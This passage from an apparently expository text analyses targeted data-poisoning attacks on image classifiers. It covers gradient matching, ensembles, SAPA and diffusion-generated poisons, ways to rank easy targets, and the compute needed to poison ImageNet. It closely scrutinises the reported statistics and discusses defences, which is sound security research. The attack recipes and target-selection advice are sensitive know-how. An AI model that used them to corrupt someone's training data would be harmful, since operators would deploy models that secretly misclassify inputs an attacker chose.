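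Geiping and colleagues included the augmentation in the optimisation, drawing a new random transformation for every poison in each step. A pixel of the transformed picture usually falls between the pixels of the stored one, so the program computes its value as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels (bilinear interpolation). For a point a quarter of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125.

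The surrogate processes the transformed picture, but the attacker can only change the stored one. The attacker therefore differentiates 𝓑 with respect to the transformed pixels and passes the derivatives back through the interpolation, using the same weights. A derivative of 8 at the transformed pixel adds 3, 1, 3 and 1 to the derivatives of the four stored pixels. These contributions are summed for each stored pixel over every transformed pixel computed from it, and signed Adam then updates the stored pixel.

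Over many steps this favours changes that work in most positions, because signed Adam hardly moves a pixel if brightening it helps in one position and hurts in the next. The technique adds almost no computation, because the surrogate still processes each poison once per step and the only extra work is the resampling. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's random draws, but must guess what kind of augmentation the victim uses. Shifts and mirroring are easy to guess, since most people who train image classifiers use them.

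### Restarts and ensembles

The result depends on the random starting perturbation, so the standard attack runs eight times and keeps the run with the lowest 𝓑. Because 𝓑 is computed on the surrogate, this selection needs no test victims, but a lower 𝓑 also does not guarantee higher poison success. Each run takes as much compute as about 5 epochs of training, so all eight together take as much as training the surrogate.

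A more direct way to prepare for unknown weights is to use an ensemble of several surrogates trained from different initial weights. The attacker looks for perturbations that align the gradients on all of them, so a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one network gains little. Each additional surrogate must be trained and adds computation to every optimisation step. Eight surrogates with eight restarts take about 640 epochs, eight times as many as the standard attack but far fewer than MetaPoison's nearly 9,000.

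Extra restarts and surrogates help only modestly. Fowl's dissertation plots every combination of one or eight restarts with one, two, four or eight surrogates. Poison success is between roughly 86% and 100% in every case, while the time to compute the poisons ranges from about 20 minutes to several hours. Even a single run on a single surrogate usually succeeded if the attacker used augmentation.

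The harder benchmark from the first section, with a perturbation bound of 8 and 100 fixed targets, leaves more room for improvement. There, Geiping and colleagues reached 45% on ResNet-18 with one surrogate and 55% with four. If each of the 100 trials is a single training, both figures have an error of about 5 points, so the gain of 10 points could still be chance. (Ensembles that mix architectures serve another purpose, which is to attack a victim whose architecture is unknown.)

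Geiping and colleagues also write that differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models. Their evidence is a poison success rate of 78.75% with eight surrogates and no augmentation by the attacker, but the table lists the victim as not augmenting either. If that is correct, adding seven surrogates lowered poison success from 100% to 78.75%, and the test has no bearing on augmentation. The entry is the same in two versions of the paper, but it is probably a mistake. The ensemble probably raised success against an augmenting victim from 32.5% to 78.75%, though the published table isn't enough to confirm this.

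### What ten targets can separate

The table below compares variants of the attack with the standard version. The error for each difference assumes the two results are independent.

| Variant | Poison success | Standard error | Gap to standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 91.25% | 6.14 | – |
| Attacker does not augment | 32.5% | 12.27 | 58.75 ± 13.7 |
| Eight surrogates, attacker does not augment | 78.75% | 11.77 | 12.5 ± 13.3 |
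| 50 steps instead of 250 | 40% | 10.87 | 51.25 ± 12.5 |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine | 61.25% | 9.75 | 30 ± 11.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 77.5% | 9.32 | 13.75 ± 11.2 |

The effects of augmentation and of the number of steps are each about four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of cosine over Euclidean distance is 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. The gaps for the Carlini-Wagner loss and the ensemble are close to one standard error, so a different draw of ten targets could reverse them. All variants were tested on the same targets, so comparing them target by target might be more precise, but the tables contain only averages.

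The standard errors are this large because failures cluster on a few targets. If the 80 trainings of the standard attack were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 6.14. The published value fits only one split of the seven failures, with five on one target, two on another and none on the remaining eight. This calculation divides by the number of cases when computing the standard deviation, which also reproduces most of the other standard errors. Repeated failures on one more of the ten targets would have lowered the average by up to 10 points.

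More victims per target would not help much. Two other tables also list the standard attack, both at 90%, so the average barely changed. Geiping and colleagues warn in their code documentation that some examples are very easy and others very hard, and that a new random draw can give very different results. Even the 100% result, with its standard error of zero, is uncertain, because if a quarter of all possible targets were immune, a random sample of ten would include no immune targets about 6% of the time.

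An independent test with more trials had a much lower average success rate. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 models, and the attack succeeded in 35% of them. The success rate depends strongly on the perturbation bound. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) used a bound of 16 because clean-label attacks with a bound of 8 rarely succeeded. In these experiments, crafting a poisoned set took about an hour on one GPU, and training on it took another 30 minutes.

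### Number of steps and quality of the surrogate

Cutting the optimisation from 250 steps to 50 reduces its computation by four fifths, but the attack then fails more often than it succeeds. Using fewer restarts is a better way to save computation. One optimisation of 250 steps needs fewer passes through the surrogate than eight of 50 steps, and in Fowl's plot it still succeeded in more than four out of five training runs.

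Training the surrogate for less time could also reduce computation, though as the last section described, this works better at a bound of 16 than at 8. *Witches' Brew* gives the bound as 8 for both the easier and the harder setting, but the easier one must be 16, because that is the experiment's other bound and it gives the attacker more freedom.

### Several targets at once

An attacker may want to have more than one image misclassified. The adversarial loss is then the sum of the losses on all targets, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. If there are k target gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine between their sum and any one of them is

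$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Even poisons that matched the sum perfectly would have an alignment of only 0.5 with each of four targets, and 0.25 with each of sixteen. Geiping and colleagues drew the targets at random from one class, so the targets had little in common beyond that class.

| Targets | Budget | Budget per target | Success per target | Misclassified targets per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
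| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.5% | 26% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4% | 0.25% | 18% | 2.9 |

Geiping and colleagues explain the decline by the smaller budget available for each target. This can only be part of the reason, because success also fell from 90% to 31% as targets were added with the budget held at 1% for each. Conflicting gradients would explain this better. A larger budget did not reliably help either. When it rose from 4% to 6%, poison success fell from 95% to 90% for one target and from 65% to 46% for four. Geiping and colleagues do not explain the fall for four targets.

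These budgets are also large relative to a single class. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and all poisons come from the adversarial class, so a budget of 1% of the training set alters a tenth of that class and a budget of 6% alters 3,000 images. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified does better to concentrate on a single target. Targeting sixteen images produces about three errors per victim model, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which of the images are misclassified.

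### Unchanged accuracy on other images

The CIFAR-10 experiments support the luggage example, in which the operator checked the system on validation images and found nothing wrong. With the standard attack, average accuracy on images other than the target was 92.08%, compared with 92.22% for networks trained on clean data, a difference of 14 images in a test set of 10,000. Across seven combinations of restarts and surrogates, the poisoned networks ranged from 0.24 points worse than the clean ones to 0.04 points better. The clean averages varied between 92.13% and 92.27%, so an operator who sees 92.1% has no reason to suspect an attack.

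### Comparison with earlier objectives

Geiping and colleagues compared objectives by replacing 𝓑 with the feature-collision objectives of Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope, while keeping the rest of their procedure, with one surrogate and differentiable augmentation. They also ran the full MetaPoison method with its 24 surrogates. The budget was 1%.

| Method | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
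|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% (± 9.43) | 90% (± 3.87) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% (± 7.66) | 3.75% (± 3.56) |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% (± 12.85) | 1.25% (± 1.19) |
| MetaPoison | 35% (± 11.01) | 42.5% (± 8.33) |

The feature-collision attacks almost never worked on ResNet-18. Poison Frogs succeeded in one of 80 trainings and Bullseye Polytope in three, which were probably all on the same target, judging by the standard error. A clean network with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of images, or about 0.9% for each of the nine wrong classes, so roughly one success in 80 is expected even without an attack.

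On the small network, by contrast, Bullseye Polytope performed so similarly to gradient matching that a test on ten targets can't show which is better. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the network's shallowness, but the perturbation bound was also twice as large, and either difference could be the cause. It is also unclear which method the numbers belong to, because a version of the paper without Bullseye Polytope lists the same 78.75% and 3.75%, with the same errors, under Poison Frogs. The conclusion for ResNet-18 is the same either way, since both methods were close to zero.

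The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair. Its developers had tuned it for a bound of 8 combined with a change of colours, which this test did not allow for in the same way. On the small network it did worse at a bound of 32 than at 16, so Geiping and colleagues reported the result at 16. The gap between the two methods on ResNet-18 is still about five times its error. With a single surrogate, MetaPoison did not succeed on either network.

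### Later attacks on single targets

Researchers have since reported higher success than with gradient matching, mostly by building on it. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) introduced SAPA, which deals with the difference between the surrogate's weights and the victim's. The attacker computes the adversarial gradient a on the surrogate, moves the weights a short distance ρ along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point:

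$$v = \rho\,\frac{a(\theta)}{\|a(\theta)\|}, \qquad a_{\text{SAPA}} = a(\theta + v)$$

Moving along the gradient raises the adversarial loss, so θ + v is approximately the nearby network on which the attack does worst. The attacker then optimises the poisons to match the gradient from this network instead of the original one, aiming for poisons that still work when the victim's weights differ from the surrogate's. The attacker computes the new gradient only once, before the optimisation starts, so this adds little computation.

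The SAPA experiments trained ResNet-18 victims for 160 epochs and repeated each setting 50 times. With a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, SAPA succeeded in 80.1% of cases and plain gradient matching in 72.9%, a gap of about 1.5 times its error. SAPA's advantage was clearer at a bound of 8, with 48.4% against 35.4%, and at a bound of 4 the rates were 16.7% and 10.3%. SAPA also succeeded more often when the victims used Mix-Up, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images and their labels, with 65.5% against 58.4%.

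A footnote in the SAPA paper attributes the low result for gradient matching, 72.9% instead of about 90%, to Geiping and colleagues having trained their victims for only 40 epochs. This is plausible, but the targets were different too. The results for Bullseye Polytope, Poison Frogs and MetaPoison at a bound of 16 almost exactly match those from 2020, although these victims supposedly trained four times as long. They may be the old figures rather than new measurements, so the fairest comparison is between SAPA and gradient matching.

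In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) changed the images from which the attack starts. They reasoned that some images are much better suited to poisoning than others, and that an attacker can generate suitable ones instead of searching for them. Their method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. At each step, a classifier steers the image towards the adversarial class, and a small extra adjustment lowers the gradient-matching loss. The resulting images look like ordinary members of the class but often share colours with the target. The attacker then perturbs them with ordinary gradient matching, within the usual bound, and keeps the poisons with the lowest loss.

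Souri and colleagues, who include Geiping and Fowl, report far higher success than earlier attacks, with far fewer poisons. Part of the gain comes from a more permissive threat model. In *Witches' Brew*, the perturbation bound limits how far a poison may differ from an existing photograph, whereas here it only limits changes to a picture the attacker has already generated. The attacker must therefore be able to add new pictures, for example by uploading them for others to collect, rather than only retouch those in an existing dataset.

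*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) describes an attack that minimises both the cosine objective and the Euclidean distance between the gradients, and retrains the model on the poisoned data several times during the optimisation. On ResNet-18 the distance is usually above 10,000, while the cosine objective never exceeds 2, so one version of the attack divides the distance by the length of the adversarial gradient before adding the two. The attack aims to have a physical object misclassified under varying conditions, which is harder than changing the class of one fixed photograph, so its results are not directly comparable with those for single images.

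None of these attacks has replaced the original as a test case. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a way to clean poisoned training data and uses gradient matching as its attack on networks trained from scratch. These tests use 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, bounds of 8, 16 and 22, and 20 trials with different targets.

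## How success varies with the target and the random seed

An average poison success of 80% could mean that the attack works on every target in 80% of training runs, or that it always works on 80% of targets and never on the rest. To find out which is closer, Xu, Lu and colleagues ran gradient matching on many more targets than the ten random cases in *Witches' Brew*. They released the study in 2025 as *Not All Samples Are Equal* and revised it in 2026 as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* In the main experiments, the victims are ResNet-18 networks trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 1%.

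### Nine hundred pairs

Xu and colleagues targeted the first 100 airplane images in the test set, pairing each with each of the nine other classes as the adversarial class. For each of these 900 pairs, they trained eight victims with different seeds. Mean poison success was 78.94%. The attack succeeded on all eight seeds for 58.67% of the pairs, on four to seven seeds for 24%, and on three or fewer for 17.44%.

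Chance alone would not produce this spread. If every pair had the same 78.94% probability of success, about 15% of pairs would succeed on all eight seeds and about 1% on three or fewer. Excluding the pairs that always succeeded lowers the average success rate to 49%. A random sample of ten pairs has about a 15% chance of including none of the 17.44% that mostly fail.

If the attack succeeds on 50% of seeds, the attacker in the luggage example has a single 50% chance, because the operator trains once and the finished network always classifies the same picture the same way. The attacker cannot try again, but can estimate the odds beforehand by training their own victim networks on the finished poisons, and can abandon a pair that does badly. An operator who regularly retrains on the same data gives the attacker a new 50% chance each time. The chance that at least one of three successive models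 makes the mistake is then 87.5%, though the next retraining may also remove the mistake.

### Ranking targets by clean training

Xu and colleagues suspected that a target is hard to poison if ordinary networks find it easy to classify. To measure this, they trained M networks on clean data, recorded each network's answer for the target after each of N epochs, and computed the share of correct answers, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

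$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big\{\hat y(x^t,\theta_{m,n}) = y^t\big\}$$

Here ŷ is the class with the highest score, yᵗ is the target's true class, θₘ,ₙ are the weights of network m after epoch n, and 𝟙 is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, the EPA of a CIFAR-10 image is an average over 4,000 predictions, and computing it doesn't require an attack.

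They then selected the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. They attacked each of these 1,000 images using eight seeds for each of the nine adversarial classes, for a total of 72,000 runs. For airplanes, poison success was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA images. The gap was smaller for cats and dogs, which are generally easy to poison. Clean networks classify only 82.66% of cats and 85.73% of dogs correctly, compared with more than 90% in every other class.

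Since each class has 1,000 test images, these groups are the top and bottom 5% of the class. For three individual cars, the attack succeeded in 22% of runs at an EPA of 0.9988, 90% at 0.6775 and 99% at 0.0275. Most of the change therefore seems to happen close to an EPA of 1. A test with another architecture, VGG-13, fits this pattern. With "bird" as the adversarial class, the success rate was 22% for high-EPA images, 78% for middle and 100% for low, though each group probably had only four images.

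EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have for new images, so Xu and colleagues also propose the dominant prediction score. This is the share of predictions that go to the most frequent class, whether or not that class is correct. Among the 20% of test images with the highest scores, the most frequent class is the true one 99.55% of the time. Among the 20% with the lowest scores, this falls to about 46%. The score is also a poor substitute for EPA when clean networks consistently misclassify an image, because the image's dominant prediction score is then high but its EPA is low.

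### Smaller budgets and final confidence

Dogs are so easy to poison at a budget of 1% that EPA makes almost no difference. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on dogs with smaller budgets, and the two groups moved apart:

| Budget | Poison success, high EPA | Poison success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
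| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

A larger budget does not make up for a hard target. In a separate test on the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA and the ten with the lowest, success on the hard images was 63.8% at a budget of 1%, peaked at 77.5% at 2%, and was 72.5% at 5%. On the easy images, a budget of 0.1% (50 poisons) was enough for 70% success, about the same as 5% (2,500 poisons) achieved on the hard ones.

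A simpler measure would be the confidence of a fully trained clean network, meaning the probability it gives to the true class. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes with "bird" as the adversarial class. The first group had an average EPA of 0.9955 and a final confidence of 0.9985, and the attack succeeded in 46.8% of runs. The second had a lower EPA of 0.9249 but a slightly higher confidence of 0.9999, and the attack succeeded in 90.5% of runs. Final confidence is close to 1 for both groups, so it doesn't separate them. EPA also reflects the earlier epochs, when networks misclassified the second group about three times per 40-epoch training run and the first group about once every five or six runs.

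The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the second group included only images with confidence above 0.98. It shows that high confidence does not protect an image from the attack. Confidence might still predict whether the attack succeeds across all images, including those the networks are unsure about.

### Poisoning distance

EPA is the same for all nine adversarial classes, although the same airplane may be easy to turn into a ship and hard to turn into a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that depend on the adversarial class. The first, poisoning distance, starts from a clean network with weights θ_c and asks how large a single step along the network's adversarial gradient a has to be before the target receives the adversarial class:

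$$\delta = \min\big\{\eta > 0 : \hat y(x^t,\, \theta_c - \eta\, a) = y^{\text{adv}}\big\}$$

An attacker who could edit the weights directly might take this step. Gradient matching is meant to make the victim's training move the weights in the same direction.

In the two-feature model from the section on computing poisons, weights of (1, −1) give the target (1, 2) a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27 for the adversarial class. The adversarial gradient is −0.73 times the target, so a step of size η raises the score by 0.73 × 5 × η, and the step size δ is 0.27. The weights move a distance of δ times the length of a, which is 0.45. If the weights start at (2, −2), they have to move twice as far, but δ rises only to 0.45. Two targets with the same δ may therefore require different changes to the network.

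Xu and colleagues find δ by binary search and average it over eight clean networks. The search assumes that every step larger than δ also produces the adversarial class, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. The measure needs only a trained network's weights and no training data, and computing it for all nine adversarial classes takes 1.3 seconds per image and network.

One test of whether δ predicts success compared the adversarial classes with the lowest and highest success for each true class. For ships, the hardest class had 67% success and an average δ of 0.119, while the easiest had 93% and 0.085. The easier class had the smaller average δ for eight of the ten true classes, all except cats and horses. Random guessing would do at least this well about 5% of the time. δ also varies widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.026 to 0.048, while the two averages for a true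 class differ by at most 0.034. Among images with similar EPA, ranking by δ spread success rates more widely than ranking by EPA. δ therefore adds information on average, but a prediction for a single pair remains uncertain.

### A lower bound on the budget

The other measure concerns how strongly the clean images resist the change. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), which studies how many poisons an attacker needs before training can converge to a given set of weights θ_p.

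Training comes to rest where the gradients of the clean and poisoned images cancel. Let W be the weights of the last layer, G the average gradient with respect to W at θ_p, and b the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images. Then

$$G_{\text{clean}} + b\,G_{\text{poison}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \langle W, G_{\text{clean}}\rangle = -b\,\langle W, G_{\text{poison}}\rangle$$

For a single image with class scores h, predicted probabilities p and label y, the inner product of W with the gradient is ⟨h, p − e_y⟩. If it is positive, a training step on the image shrinks the last layer's weights, and if it is negative, the step enlarges them. When the clean images shrink the weights at θ_p, the poisons have to enlarge them by the same amount. But one poison can contribute only so much. With ten classes and equal scores for the nine wrong ones, its contribution is greatest when the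 labelled class leads by about 2.1. At a larger lead the network is so sure of the label that the gradient becomes short. This limit gives the bound

$$b \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle W, G_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

where c is the number of classes, e in this formula is Euler's number, and 𝒲 is Lambert's function, defined by 𝒲(x)·exp(𝒲(x)) = x. For ten classes the denominator is 1.10. Xu and colleagues print the argument of 𝒲 as c − 1/e, which would make the denominator 1.72 and every τ about 36% too small. The ranking of targets would stay the same, because the factor is the same for all of them.

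They set θ_p to the weights reached by the step of size δ. Calculating τ then requires the clean training set and takes about 30 seconds per image for all nine classes. Like δ, τ was smaller for the easier adversarial class in eight of ten cases, but this time the exceptions were dogs and horses.

τ is a lower bound on the budget needed to reach one particular set of weights. Many other weights also give the target the adversarial class, so an attack may succeed with a budget below τ. Lu and colleagues, for example, chose weights that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 percentage points. Reaching those weights requires a budget of about 33% according to the ten-class formula. Their attack could not reach them with a budget of 3%, but it still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. In attacks of the airplane-to-ship kind, the average values of τ lie between 0.04% and 0.34%, well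 below the budget of 1%. On average, then, the bound does not rule out any of these attacks, but τ is still useful for ranking pairs.

### How far the measures can be trusted

The gap between 47.28% and 93.83% comes from comparing the two ends of the EPA scale. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so a linear relationship with EPA accounts for just 2% of the variation in success. With 200 images, a correlation this far from zero arises by chance about 4% of the time. The dominant prediction score had a weaker correlation with success, at −0.095, which chance could easily explain. Both correlations were stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511 and −0.390.

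Xu and colleagues regard the negative signs as confirmation, but the correlations are too weak to help much in predicting whether an attack on an ordinary image will succeed. They may be weak partly because they measure only a linear relationship. If success rises steeply as EPA drops just below 1 and then levels off, as it appears to for the three cars, a linear correlation understates the connection. A rank correlation would be a better test.

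On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, ranking targets by EPA did not predict which were easiest to poison. With VGG-16 victims and a budget of 0.05%, gradient matching for one adversarial class succeeded in 65.6% of runs on high-EPA images, 84.4% on middle ones and 25.0% on low ones. For a second adversarial class, the rates were 78.1%, 93.8% and 53.1%. In both cases the low-EPA images, which were supposed to be the easiest targets, were the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect underfitting, since with only 500 training images per class the networks' predictions fluctuate too much during training.

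The 2025 version reported the opposite result for the same true class, adversarial classes, architecture and budget. Success was 18.8% on high-EPA images and 81.2% on low-EPA images, which the paper presented as support for EPA. It used four images per group and computed EPA from eight networks instead of 100. Groups this small could produce either result by chance, so the TinyImageNet results are weak evidence for or against the measure.

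Another problem is that a mistake the network would have made without poison can count as a success. This also affected the comparison with earlier objectives. Xu and colleagues report that the clean model already predicts the adversarial class in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs. According to the first version, however, a pair qualified if even one of the 100 clean networks predicted the adversarial class at the final epoch, so many of the 1,135 pairs may succeed only rarely without poison.

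The researchers removed these pairs from the comparison of adversarial classes by δ and τ, but the headline averages almost certainly include them. In the first experiment, 58.67% and 17.44% are 528 and 157 of 900, the full number of pairs. The success rates for the three cars are 16, 65 and 71 out of 72, which is nine classes times eight seeds. Clean networks misclassified the third car 97% of the time, so the screening would almost certainly have removed at least one of its adversarial classes, leaving at most 64 runs.

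The effect on the airplane result is limited, however. A clean network gives an image only one class, so its mistake can count as a success for at most one of the nine adversarial classes. Such mistakes can add at most 11.1 percentage points to the average success rate over all nine. Even if the low-EPA airplanes gained the full 11.1 points this way, the attack would have succeeded in 93% of the other runs, still about twice the rate for high-EPA airplanes.

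A fine-tuning experiment by Xu and colleagues also supports the distinction between easy and hard targets. They used only targets that all clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones. In the experiments from scratch, many low-EPA targets are images that the classifier misclassifies even without poisoning, and an attacker gains less from replacing one wrong answer with another.

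### Hardest or easiest targets

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the images with the highest EPA instead of averaging over random targets. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that an attack that works only on easy targets does not reflect the real threat. Their argument makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular bag to pass the scanner and cannot alter it. Reporting success on hard targets also makes comparisons between attacks more informative, because two attacks that both succeed on nearly every easy target can differ on the hard ones.

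The operator's worst case is the easiest target, and an attacker who can choose among many bags will look for it. For such an attacker, the 58.67% of airplane pairs on which the attack succeeded with every seed matter more than the 17.44% on which it mostly failed. A defence tested only on high-EPA images could look strong but leave the easier pairs unprotected.

Averages can also hide vulnerable cases in membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) recommends testing defences on the most vulnerable records, because adding safe records to a dataset improves the average without protecting anyone. On CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack detected the most vulnerable picture 99.9% of the time, compared with 4% across the whole population.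 Similarly, adding hard targets to a poisoning benchmark would lower average success without making any easy target safer.

Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders start with the easiest targets, by inspecting low-EPA images manually, checking whether several networks disagree about them, or using certified defences. The luggage operator could do this only for pictures it already has, and the attacker's bag is unlikely to be among them. Checking for disagreement also works poorly if all the networks train on the poisoned data, because on a pair that succeeds with every seed they would all agree on the wrong answer. The operator would probably notice an attack on a pair with 50% success, since five networks with different seeds would all give the adversarial class only 3% of the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use the same rankings to choose a target.

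A histogram of success over all pairs, such as the one Xu and colleagues published for the 100 airplanes, is useful to readers with either concern. It should be reported with the number of seeds and the rate at which clean networks already predict the adversarial class. Finding the most vulnerable case is harder. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) warns that for privacy attacks this search can require an infeasible number of trained models. Eight seeds are few for poisoning, too, because a pair with a true success rate of 80% succeeds on all eight 17% of the time. Someone who searches hundreds of pairs for the best result will therefore pick some that were just lucky, and should measure the selected pairs again with new seeds.

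## Poisoning ImageNet and what it costs

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually process them at 224 × 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture has. Geiping and colleagues present gradient matching as the first attack to cause a mistake chosen by the attacker in modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset.

### Why the attack scales

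The attacker does not have to train an ImageNet classifier. Geiping and colleagues downloaded trained networks from torchvision, a public software library, and used them as surrogates. The remaining work is the optimisation, which processes only the poisons. Measured in passes through the full training set, it amounts to the budget times the number of steps times the number of restarts:

$$0.001 \times 250 \times 8 = 2 \text{ epochs}$$

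If the second differentiation doubles the work, the attack takes as much computation as four epochs of training when the budget is 0.1%, and two epochs when it is 0.05%. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 took as much as about 80 epochs, because its budget was ten times the larger of these and the attacker also trained the surrogate.

MetaPoison also has to process the clean images, so it needs nearly 9,000 epochs whatever the poison budget. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way for a ResNet-18 would take more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware. Gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours, which is less than 1/3,000 of that estimate.

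The two figures are roughly consistent. Dividing 500 days by 8,893 epochs gives 81 minutes per epoch. At that rate, gradient matching would take 5.4 hours with a budget of 0.1% and 2.7 hours with a budget of 0.05%. The MetaPoison figure is a projection, however, and Geiping and colleagues concede that caching and parallel computation could make the method less demanding in practice. They mostly used RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer product. An attacker who rented 100 of them could finish 500 GPU-days of work in five days, so a well-funded organisation could run MetaPoison on ImageNet, though most people could not.

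Testing the poisons takes far more GPU time than making them. At 81 minutes per epoch, training a victim for 40 epochs takes about 54 GPU-hours. Training eight victims for each of ten targets, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, would take 180 GPU-days for every combination of budget and perturbation bound. This is probably why Geiping and colleagues trained only one victim per poisoned dataset on ImageNet. An attacker who wants to estimate the odds of success before publishing the poisons would also need this extra time, since training even one trial victim takes more than ten times as long as making the poisons.

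### Ten targets, one victim each

Geiping and colleagues again drew ten pairs of target image and adversarial class at random. In the pair they illustrate, the attacker wants the network to classify a picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever, and the poisons are altered photographs of Labradors. Other pairs include a warthog and a bib, a burrito and a plunger, and a king snake and a hyena. With 1,000 classes, a random draw rarely produces two similar ones.

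The victim networks trained for 40 epochs on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures. Before cropping, each picture was given a border of 28 black pixels, the same proportion of its width as the four-pixel border on CIFAR-10. This allows 57 × 57 crop positions, with or without mirroring, which gives 6,498 versions of each picture, compared with 162 on CIFAR-10. Many ImageNet training routines also rescale the crops, which changes the pictures more.

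Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with budgets of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, each at perturbation bounds of 16 and 8. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, it succeeded in 80% of cases. Each case had one victim network, so the attack succeeded on eight networks out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. With ten cases per setting, success rates can only change in steps of ten points, and even the difference between eight and ten successes is too small to show that one setting is better than another.

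They also attacked VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16, and report that the attack extends to these networks. In these tests, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The attack also succeeded against a ResNet-34 at a bound of 8.

These tests use only one victim per target, so they do not show how much success on a given target depends on the seed, which mattered a great deal for some targets on CIFAR-10. With limited computing time, though, this is a sensible way to estimate the average success rate, because ten runs on ten targets give a better estimate than ten runs on two.

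Chance successes are less of a problem on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A clean network that misclassifies 30% of images would assign an image to any particular wrong class only 0.03% of the time on average. But the network would also misclassify about three in ten random targets without any poisoning, and the attacker gains less from a success on those.

The 80% is higher than the 45% that gradient matching reached on the CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same bound and a budget 20 times as large. Ten runs are too few to be sure of the gap, but larger images could help explain it. The 640 poisons in a 0.05% budget contain about 96 million adjustable pixel values, compared with 1.5 million in the 500 CIFAR-10 poisons, so the attacker can do more with small changes. The number of clean images that work against the attack could also contribute to the gap.

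### The budget as a share of a class

Because all poisons come from the adversarial class, the attacker alters a much larger share of that class than of the dataset. If the dataset has c equally large classes, the share is c times the budget:

| Dataset | Budget | Poisons | Images per class | Share of the adversarial class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 10% |
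| ImageNet | 0.01% | 128 | about 1,300 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 0.05% | 640 | about 1,300 | 49% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 1,280 | about 1,300 | 98% |

At a budget of 0.1% of the training set, the attacker alters nearly every Labrador image, so the budget cannot go much higher. At 0.05%, where the attack succeeded in eight of ten cases, the attacker alters half of them. Saying that the attack alters a tiny fraction of the data is therefore correct for the whole dataset but misleading for the Labrador class.

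This share may help explain why such small budgets work on ImageNet. The clean images that most directly oppose the attack are those of the target's true class. At a budget of 0.05%, ImageNet has about 1,300 clean otter images and 640 poisoned Labradors, or two clean images for each poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of the true class and 500 poisons, or ten for each. The victim also trains on poisons about equally often in both cases, with 640 × 40 = 25,600 uses on ImageNet and 500 × 40 = 20,000 on CIFAR-10, although the poisoned percentage is 20 times higher on CIFAR-10.

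In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which introduced the CIFAR-10 poisoning benchmark, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reject the percentage of training data poisoned as a measure for comparing attacks. When they tested older methods at a fixed percentage, success depended strongly on the size of the dataset. Studies can avoid most of this confusion by also reporting the number of poisons and their share of the class.

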